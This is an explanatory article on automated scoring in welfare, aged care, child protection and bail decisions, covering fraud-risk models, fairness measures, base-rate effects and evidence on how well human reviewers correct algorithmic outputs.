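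The bill would let qualified assessors change a result that is wrong in their clinical judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and people assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm had assessed them wrongly. Aged Care Insite describes the override as a power to act when the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. If assessors used it only in that direction, it would reduce wrongful refusals but not excessive awards, and the cost would rise.

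In July the government instead offered assessors a way to refer complex cases to the department when the funding level doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Liao explains that assessors can change the information that goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the level. Changing the information should help if the assessor left something out. But if all Mrs Hall's answers were correct and the formula gave them too little weight, running it again would produce the same level.

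The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found in a report published on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to Orange City Life, he thought the department had set up legal rules without understanding important parts of them, and might still not understand them. He also thought a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency, even though consistency is its main justification.

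Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not find out how it turned answers into results. A year earlier, a departmental official had written that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be accurate, since even a simple formula is opaque to people who have never seen it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining automated decisions and on auditing them.

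The most important of the report's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Anderson also wanted an independent review of the system. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) adds that he asked for stronger audits and clearer explanations of how to challenge a decision, and describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. His investigation supports the criticism of how the department built and ran the system. It did not test whether the software's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so it can't show whether assessors would choose better levels.

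The department only "noted" the recommendation to restore the override. By then ministers had become less confident in the tool and said they had heard the system "isn't always getting it right". On 16 October they had announced another review route for exceptional circumstances, which they expect to open in January 2027. They have also commissioned an independent review of how the software sets funding levels and priority, and promised to publish its report in the first half of 2027.

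In November a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations. One was to change the law immediately to let a person intervene at the point of assessment. That would help Mrs Hall sooner than a review, because she would not have to receive the wrong level and then find the energy to contest it. Labor senators on the committee declined to comment until the final report, and the committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027.

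The committee was still asking for a change in the law four months after the Senate passed its bill. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives to become law, and a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there.

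## Scores that choose whom to investigate

An Australian assessor meets the applicant before the software sets the level of care. In fraud control, the software usually comes first and determines whose claim an official will examine. Officials tend to describe such a score as an aid to staff, but it can still do harm, and most of the people it flags may have made no mistake.

### How a score is made

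Since May 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a predictive model to check requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Advances are for people who can't wait for their first regular payment. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. Developers start with past claims and what staff found out about them. They choose which facts the model may use, known as features, and fit the model to link those facts to fraud or error. The model then gives each new request a score that estimates how likely the request is to be wrong. Requests that score above a set threshold go to a caseworker, and payment stops until the caseworker responds.

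Amsterdam built a similar model, Smart Check, for welfare applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 features and sent every application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The features did not include gender or ethnic background, but other facts can indicate them. A previous address abroad, for example, would be a fair clue to where somebody was born.

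The past cases are the weakest part of this method, because investigators never checked most claims. Suppose a city has two districts, each with 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong. Investigators distrust the first district, so they check 2,000 randomly chosen claims there and only 500 in the second. They find about 100 wrong claims in the first and 25 in the second. If a developer counts every unchecked claim as correct, the model will rate the first district four times as risky, although both have the same error rate.

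Training the model only on checked claims would avoid that mistake here, since 5 per cent of them are wrong in both districts. But investigators seldom pick claims at random. If they check foreigners on a slight suspicion and citizens only on a strong one, they will find wrong claims among a smaller share of the foreigners they check than of the citizens, and the model will underestimate how likely foreigners' claims are to be wrong. Old records can therefore bias a model for or against a group, and developers can't tell which from the records alone.

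The records also contain opinions. Amsterdam admitted that its staff's labelling of past cases was open to subjective interpretation. Once a model is running, the cases it selects become the next set of records. The DWP feeds review results back into its model, but it also sends caseworkers a random control group, which gives it some information about requests the model would have let through.

### The base rate

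Even a model trained on perfect records would flag many honest people if the base rate, here the share of claims that are wrong, were low. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 claims are wrong, and a model flags 60 per cent of the wrong claims and 5 per cent of the correct ones. It would flag 1,800 wrong claims and 4,850 correct ones.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,850 | 6,650 |
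| Not flagged | 1,200 | 92,150 | 93,350 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,650 people flagged, 1,800 (27 per cent) have a wrong claim. An investigator who hears that the model clears 95 per cent of correct claims could easily think that a flag is 95 per cent certain to be right, and would then begin nearly three-quarters of her cases by suspecting someone who has done nothing wrong.

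Yet this is quite a good model. If the agency picked 6,650 people at random, it would find only about 200 wrong claims, and the model finds nine times as many.

The share of flagged people who have a wrong claim depends heavily on the base rate of wrong claims. If 1 per cent of all claims were wrong, 11 per cent of the people flagged by the same model would have a wrong claim, compared with 57 per cent if 10 per cent of all claims were wrong. A model that was useful for one benefit, or for a sample of suspicious cases, can therefore flag mostly people with correct claims when an agency applies it to another benefit or to the whole caseload. In the original example, a stricter threshold might catch 30 per cent of wrong claims and flag 1 per cent of correct ones. The model would then flag 1,870 people, about half of whom would have a wrong claim, but it would miss 2,100 wrong claims instead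 of 1,200.

A claim can also be wrong without being fraudulent. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Parliament in evidence that the government's own mistakes caused 686,756 of the new Universal Credit overpayments recorded in 2023/24. So some of the 1,800 people whom the model flags correctly may have reported everything they should.

### A human makes the final decision

Officials usually answer these worries by saying that a person makes the decision. Freedom News' *DWP bring in discriminatory AI to detect 'fraud'* (2024) reports that Peter Schofield, then the DWP's most senior official, told MPs in January 2024 that a human being always made the final decision on whether to launch a fraud investigation. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the results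 differed between protected groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) shows that the minister, Lilian Greenwood, gave none of these figures and replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

Her answer can be true because it includes the word "directly". The advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review, and the department distinguishes reviews from investigations. Claimants, however, are affected as soon as the model selects them, because their payments stop and they have to find more evidence. For most people the delay is short, with a median of one day, about the same as for other fraud checks. But the median doesn't show how long the longest delays last, and people who ask for an advance often have no other money.

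Being selected for investigation can have serious consequences. In Amsterdam, investigators may ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. Stevens's *Risky business* describes British claimants who lost their payments for months after the DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP told a parliamentary debate that 29 of her constituents had contacted her about suspended payments. Whatever produced those flags, the suspensions came before any finding of fraud.

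In these systems, a person decides whether the claim is correct, but nobody may have considered whether there was good reason to investigate the claimant. The DWP removes the score and mixes in random cases so that caseworkers don't know which referrals came from the model. This is a sensible guard against automation bias, but the caseworker then can't tell the claimant why the department chose her, or notice that the reason was a bad one. Somebody else would have to check the reasons, for instance by sampling flagged claims each month and asking whether the facts behind each score justified an investigation.

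### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands is the usual example of the dangers of fraud scores. In its childcare benefits scandal, a model selected people for officials to investigate, but most of the harm came afterwards, from the officials' actions and a harsh reading of the law. The Rainforest Journalism Fund writes, correctly, that biased algorithms victimised innocent Dutch citizens, but this leaves out much of what went wrong.

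Dutch childcare benefit helps working parents pay for nurseries and childminders. A branch of the tax administration paid it in advance, using parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrected the amount later. A paperwork mistake could therefore leave parents owing a great deal of money. In 2013 the press reported that a gang had used people brought from Bulgaria to collect Dutch benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher controls.

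From 2013 the benefits office scored applications with a predictive model, which it called a risk classification model, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two parents with the same income and childcare could get different scores because one was not a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff were not told why a score was high, so they did not know what to look for.

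Officials also chose whom to investigate without using the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies together with their customers. In 2014 the office stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven, before it had established whether any particular family had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017. Parents who sent in documents often couldn't find out what was still missing. Officials labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from the normal arrangements for repaying a debt in instalments.

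Officials and judges interpreted the law in a way that made small mistakes ruinous. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The benefit covers €9,000 and she pays the other €1,000, but she can prove only €600 of that. If the office adjusted her benefit in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have to repay €360. Under the "all or nothing" interpretation, she would have to repay the full €9,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost.

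Of the tens of thousands of families harmed, many fell deep into debt and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the officials. The government resigned the next month.

A fair model would have spread the suffering more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but it would not have prevented it. A family chosen at random would have faced the same demand for €9,000, and the families in Eindhoven lost their payments without being scored. Under a milder law, the biased model would still have been unjust, because foreign parents would have received more demands for documents, but a missing receipt would not have bankrupted them. An agency needs better reasons for selecting someone when the consequences of being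 selected are more severe.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, a second Dutch system often confused with the childcare model, linked records from many public bodies to produce reports on people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

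The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it. They objected that nobody outside could check what SyRI did. The state denied that the system learned from data but would not disclose its risk indicators, so the court couldn't establish what kind of software it was. People did not automatically learn that there was a report about them. The court also thought that using the system only in so-called problem districts could reinforce prejudice against the people living there.

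The SyRI judgment is relevant to the assurance that a human makes the decision. A SyRI report had no direct legal consequence because an official still had to investigate, but the court found that the report itself significantly affected a person's private life. How far data protection law treats a score as a decision is a separate question.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do it fairly

Amsterdam designed Smart Check after these failures, so it is a better test of whether careful design can make a fraud score fair. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, had earlier asked Rotterdam and France's social security agency about their models. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and documents at once and ran tests for them on its own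 data.

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants, be right about more of those it did investigate, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, and called in academics and consultants. In an entry in the public register of algorithms, the city promised to judge after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports.

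The city first tried the model on real applications without letting the results affect anyone. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than people with it, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. How bad this looks depends on the measure. These are the figures that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model:

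| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged foreigners on the first three measures, but on the last it disadvantaged the Dutch, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. Amsterdam chose the second measure as its standard so that needless investigations would burden both groups equally.

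No model can satisfy all four measures when the groups have different base rates. Imagine two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 100 wrong claims in the first and 200 in the second, and a model that flags 60 per cent of wrong claims and 5 per cent of correct ones in both. It flags 105 people in the first group, of whom 45 have correct claims, and 160 in the second, of whom 40 do. People with correct claims are equally likely to be flagged in either group, but 43 per cent of flags are mistaken in the first group and only 25 per cent in the second. A developer can equalise those percentages only by treating correct claimants in the two groups differently. In Amsterdam the base rates came from caseworkers' judgements, so part of the difference between Dutch and foreign applicants may have come from the caseworkers' perceptions rather than the applications.

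The city then tried to remove the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among applicants who had nothing to investigate. In tests, this nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the gap between full-time parents and other people grew, because correcting bias on one characteristic can worsen it on another.

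From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. The model mostly increased the number of investigations and hardly changed the chance of finding something worth investigating. Amsterdam announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the pilot.

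The model flagged too many people because the threshold that suited its training data was too low for the people it scored in the pilot. Staff judged that more than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it means that a model that passes a fairness test on last year's applicants may still be unfair to this year's. The pilot lasted only three months, and one city's failure can't show that every such model will fail. The city did better than most in saying beforehand what would count as success, measuring it and stopping when the model fell short.

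### Universal Credit reviews

The DWP has also measured the fairness of its advances model, although it withheld the first results. Its annual report for 2023–24 reported no "immediate concerns of discrimination". In July 2025 the department published a fuller assessment, which compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers confirmed fraud in the flagged requests. The model flagged too many people aged 45 and over and too many foreign nationals. It was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection, and the department decided to keep it.

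The department could test only age, out of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, because too few claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, said earlier DWP tools also flagged disabled people disproportionately. The published assessment can't confirm this or rule it out, which is a weakness because the department pays benefits to so many disabled people.

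A much larger programme may soon use a similar model. Targeted Case Review checks existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes. A claimant has two weeks to send evidence and then answers questions by telephone. The department can suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. Until now the department has used simple rules to choose claims, and has picked some at random. In November 2026 it disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model on live claims to help choose which ones to review.

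The department defends the model by saying that it only helps to select cases and that staff will always make the decisions. Sarah Healey, its most senior official, said that the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did badly. A spokesperson added that the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion. Most of those savings came from claims picked by the old rules, so they are a reason to carry out reviews but not evidence for the model.

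The Department for Work and Pensions also says in *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments* that these reviews "are not fraud investigations", but reviewers who suspect fraud pass the claim to the counter-fraud team. A model that chooses whom to review can therefore lead indirectly to a fraud investigation, even if Greenwood's answer to Parliament remains literally true. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that there were significant questions about how to keep the process fair.

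The department will keep some of the model's criteria secret because it fears that publishing them would help people cheat. The fear is reasonable, but the department could still show the criteria to an independent auditor. It has already briefed MPs privately on the fairness of the advances model.

Critics of the reviews often cite the Administrative Fairness Lab's finding that only 21 per cent of them identify a payment error, and the department's own figures support this. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600, or 21 per cent, found something incorrect and more than 900,000 found nothing wrong. The share that found an error fell from 32 per cent in the first year to 20 per cent in 2024–25. Some of the errors were underpayments, and the people affected may have welcomed the review.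 The 21 per cent figure also predates the disclosed trial, so it does not measure the AI model's error rate.

### Random checks and caseworkers' suspicions

If scores have all these problems, an agency could select claims at random or leave the choice to its caseworkers. The DWP already reviews a random sample each year to estimate how much it overpays. In 2024–25 it found errors in 24 per cent of these claims, compared with 20 per cent in Targeted Case Review, which suggests that targeting did worse than random selection. The department says the random exercise counts mistakes of as little as 10p, while targeted reviews look for larger ones. Its equality analysis found that targeting raised the share of selected claims with errors by about 12 percentage points. Both results could be right, and the department could show whether targeting works by publishing results for random and targeted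 claims that the same staff reviewed to the same standard.

Random selection can't single out foreigners or older people, and it produces the unbiased record of errors that a predictive model needs. But it finds few errors when errors are rare. In the example of 100,000 claims, an agency would have to check 60,000 people at random to find the 1,800 wrong claims that the model finds by flagging 6,650. Random selection also doesn't make a review any easier for someone who can't find her bank statements. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Background information* mentions that some claimants leave benefit because of the annual reviews, and that some of them return soon after.

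Caseworkers can notice something odd in a file that no developer thought of, but they also bring their own prejudices. When Amsterdam examined its existing process, it found that caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men. They also appeared to be slightly easier on foreigners than on the Dutch, the opposite of the first model's bias. The city discovered this only because it collected figures on caseworkers' decisions to compare with its software. Most offices never collect such figures.

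An agency that tries out a score should therefore keep using all three methods for a while, assign a share of claims to each, and not tell investigators which method picked a file. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

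## What people do when they review a machine's output

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions defends its fraud models by saying that staff make the decisions, and the Australian Senate wants assessors to be able to correct the aged-care tool. Both expect a person to notice when the software is wrong and to accept its output when it is right. Researchers have tested this expectation in laboratories, courts and child-protection offices. Some reviewers do this well, but many accept wrong outputs or change correct ones.

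### What the policies ask for

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on how people should oversee government software. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, including all ten in the sample on American risk scores for courts and child protection. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant facts.

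Green first finds that people often can't do the checking these policies require. In the experiments he reviews, people were poor at judging how accurate a prediction was, so they rejected good advice and followed bad advice. London police officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were right about three times as often as they were. In some studies, explaining the software's output, a popular remedy, made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training helped a little. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem, because an agency adopts software that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes.

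His second finding is that requiring human review can make a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, the commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court worried that the score might be inaccurate or biased, so it required that judges see a list of these concerns and use their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. If the score may change sentences, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough, and relying on judges' discretion let the court avoid that question.

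Some evidence suggests that a human reviewer also reassures the public. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person working with software was more able and better intentioned than software alone. Two earlier studies had found no such difference, so the effect may depend on how researchers describe the reviewer's role. If the effect is real, an agency can gain trust by adding a reviewer even if that reviewer catches no errors.

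Green concludes that before agencies use a system, they should have to justify the whole of it publicly, with evidence that any human review works. Much of his evidence comes from experiments with lay people and from American criminal courts, and he mentions one child-protection office where staff did correct many of the software's errors. It would therefore help Mrs Hall's authority to know what makes reviewers succeed or fail.

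### Too much trust, too little, and the wrong kind

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead people to fail to act or to do the wrong thing. If a caseworker never asks about Mrs Hall's failing memory because the software didn't flag it, that is an error of omission. If the caseworker watches her fail to climb the stairs but still accepts the on-screen form that lists her as able to, that is an error of commission.

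People can also trust software too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it often begins when somebody sees the system make a mistake. In some experiments, people then preferred human forecasts even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm's were more accurate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a right answer to discover, such as flying and medical diagnosis, and aversion in forecasting, where even the best model will often be wrong. A welfare office does both kinds of work, so a caseworker who accepts a mistaken income figure without checking it may also ignore a sound estimate of a client's risk of falling.

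Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and disregarding it when it doesn't. An office where this happens could appear to review its software's outputs carefully, since staff would override some and accept others. The harm would show only if somebody compared the overrides for different groups.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people made a decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people gave the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation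 bias nor selective adherence.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that officials automatically defer to computers. But the experiments compared an algorithm with an expert, so people may have deferred too much to both. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made them more alert to discrimination. That alertness may not last, and officials in other countries may never have had it. Green cites studies of American courts in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This looks like selective adherence, although judges also see facts about a defendant that the score leaves out.

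Polish job centres are a clearer case of officials who hardly ever overruled the software. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used it to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help each person could get. The software was rule-based and gave fixed points for answers to a questionnaire. The clerk who interviewed the person could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with managers and a belief that the computer was objective.

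The low override rate shows that clerks' right to overrule the system made little difference to most unemployed people in Poland. It doesn't show how many categories were wrong, and it doesn't count cases where a clerk adjusted an answer to get the category she wanted, as an Australian aged-care assessor might.

Fear of trouble with managers is different from trusting the computer too much. A clerk may think the category is wrong and still leave it because changing it seems too risky. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found something similar among American bail judges by comparing cases in which they did and didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright thinks recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who presumably has less to fear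 from releasing someone if the official tool advised it. Warning officials about automation bias would not address this fear. Their managers would have to stop expecting them to justify every override while treating agreement as safe.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child-protection office that Green mentions is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a predictive model has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, using public records about everyone involved. The model estimates how likely a child is to be taken into care or reported again. If the estimated risk of a child being taken into care is very high, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

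For some time, a technical fault caused the system to calculate some scores from wrong data, for example by recording a zero where a family had a history with the agency. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga and colleagues could work out the correct scores and see what workers did when they saw wrong ones. It would be unethical to run such an experiment on purpose, since it would mean giving workers false information about children in danger.

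The workers didn't know about the fault, but they often acted as if they could see the correct score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigators who visited the families tended to agree. They accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

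Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the system wrongly marked a report for mandatory investigation, they still investigated in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent of all reports marked that way. A family could therefore be investigated because of a database error. The study can't establish that each override was justified, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and even a correct score is only a prediction.

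De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they could still hear the details of the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, an advantage newer staff will lack.

The workers also reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its decisions, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). In that research, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the tool alone would have left a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. With the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points.

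De-Arteaga and colleagues, by contrast, found that introducing the tool made little difference to racial disparities. Both results can be true because Cheng and colleagues compared the workers with a hypothetical office in which the tool decided everything, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the real office before and after it got the tool. Neither comparison shows which children needed an investigation, so a smaller gap does not by itself prove that decisions were better.

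### Judges who override

Bail allows a more direct test, because researchers can see whether released defendants committed misconduct, such as missing court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies a large city on the east coast of the United States where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The score adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. The 2023 working paper reports that judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

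A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, which is a difference of policy rather than a mistake. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. They used the differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

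At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15 per cent over the average. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The good judges were much like the others in age, politics and experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the good judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The other judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants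 after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, although that arrest was irrelevant to the cases they were deciding.

In theory, an authority could let its best reviewers override the machine and limit overrides by the rest, but it couldn't choose them by seniority. It would have to measure each reviewer's results, which is difficult for decisions without a clear outcome. Closer public attention doesn't seem to make reviewers better either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more of the recommendations to detain just before the vote and then returned to their earlier behaviour, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

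This finding comes from one city and one score. In the trial that Ben-Michael reported, judges made better bail decisions than a different points score would have. Most of the judges in the first city also decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything useful that the algorithm lacked. A social worker who spends an hour in Mrs Hall's kitchen has a much better chance of doing so.

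### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on how often the machine is wrong, as well as on the reviewer. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *h* the share of right outputs that they spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *h*

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 (10 per cent) wrong. Reviewers correct 40 per cent of the errors, or 40 decisions, but wrongly change 5 per cent of the 900 right decisions, or 45. The authority has paid for 1,000 reviews and now has 105 errors instead of 100. The table shows the results for the same reviewers with better and worse machines.

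| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 61 |

These reviewers reduce the worst machine's errors but triple the best one's. An authority that replaces its software with a more accurate model should therefore test its reviewers again, because reviews that used to help may now add errors. The reviewers might also override the new model less as they come to trust it, but then they may catch fewer of its remaining errors.

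Counting overrides is a poor way to tell whether review works. In the example, reviewers change 85 decisions out of 1,000, which would look like a sign of independent judgement in an annual report, but only 40 of the 85 changes are right. For a decision with two possible results, such as release or detention, the condition means that more than half of the overrides must be right. Decisions about care hours are harder, because a caseworker who correctly sees that six hours is wrong may replace it with another wrong figure.

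A few overrides can have a large effect if they all go the same way. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically and on a standard dataset that reviewers who may change only a limited number of recommendations can still defeat the aims of whoever introduced the system. Suppose a job centre wants to get more single mothers into training, but its advisers change a few recommendations a month, nearly always to take single mothers off courses because they assume mothers have no time. The scheme could fail even though the advisers almost always agree with the software.

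The condition also treats every error as equally harmful. If the authority sends only refusals to its reviewers, each error they fix is a wrongful refusal and each one they add is a wrongful grant. In the first example, the reviewers would prevent 40 wrongful refusals and add 45 wrongful grants, which is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than about 1.13 times as much harm as a wrongful grant. When a system flags fraud, a mistaken flag is a false accusation, so the authority would want reviewers to check the flagged cases.

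Reviewers also do more good if they see the decisions that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software can identify 200 difficult cases among the 1,000, and 60 of these are wrong, compared with 40 of the other 800. If the same reviewers look only at the difficult cases, they fix 24 errors and change 7 right decisions to wrong ones. The total number of errors falls from 100 to 83, with only a fifth of the cases reviewed. Since software often misclassifies difficult cases as easy, the authority should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases labelled easy.

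### People and machines together

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, machines and the two working together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on decisions and better on tasks such as writing. Working together improved on both when people were better than the machine, but when the machine was better, adding a person usually made the result worse, as expected from the condition for useful review.

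Those experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are out of date where language models are concerned. Many also gave the person and the machine the same facts, which left the person little to add. More recent evidence from a working agency is more encouraging.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For roughly a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the child was to be taken into foster care within two years. For the others, the team worked as before. Using the score was voluntary, and teams noted it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

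Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which neither the workers nor the model's developers controlled. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of possible harm, which included emergency visits and substance abuse, also fell slightly. The agency investigated the same share of families in both groups, so the teams with the score must have chosen better which families to investigate. The drop in the index only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and another trial could find a smaller effect.

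The workers achieved this without simply investigating the families with the highest scores. They already had access to nearly all the records behind the score, but the score summed up a family's history quickly. Their discussion notes suggest that this let them concentrate more on the new report and what had changed at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate from the data that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly because no agency could legally let the algorithm decide by itself.

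In Colorado the team had important information that the model lacked, because the model never received the text of the new report. A language model could read both that text and the whole family file. It might therefore predict better, but the workers would have less to add, and the Colorado result can't show whether their review would still help. Anything they added would have to come from another source, such as a telephone call to the child's school.

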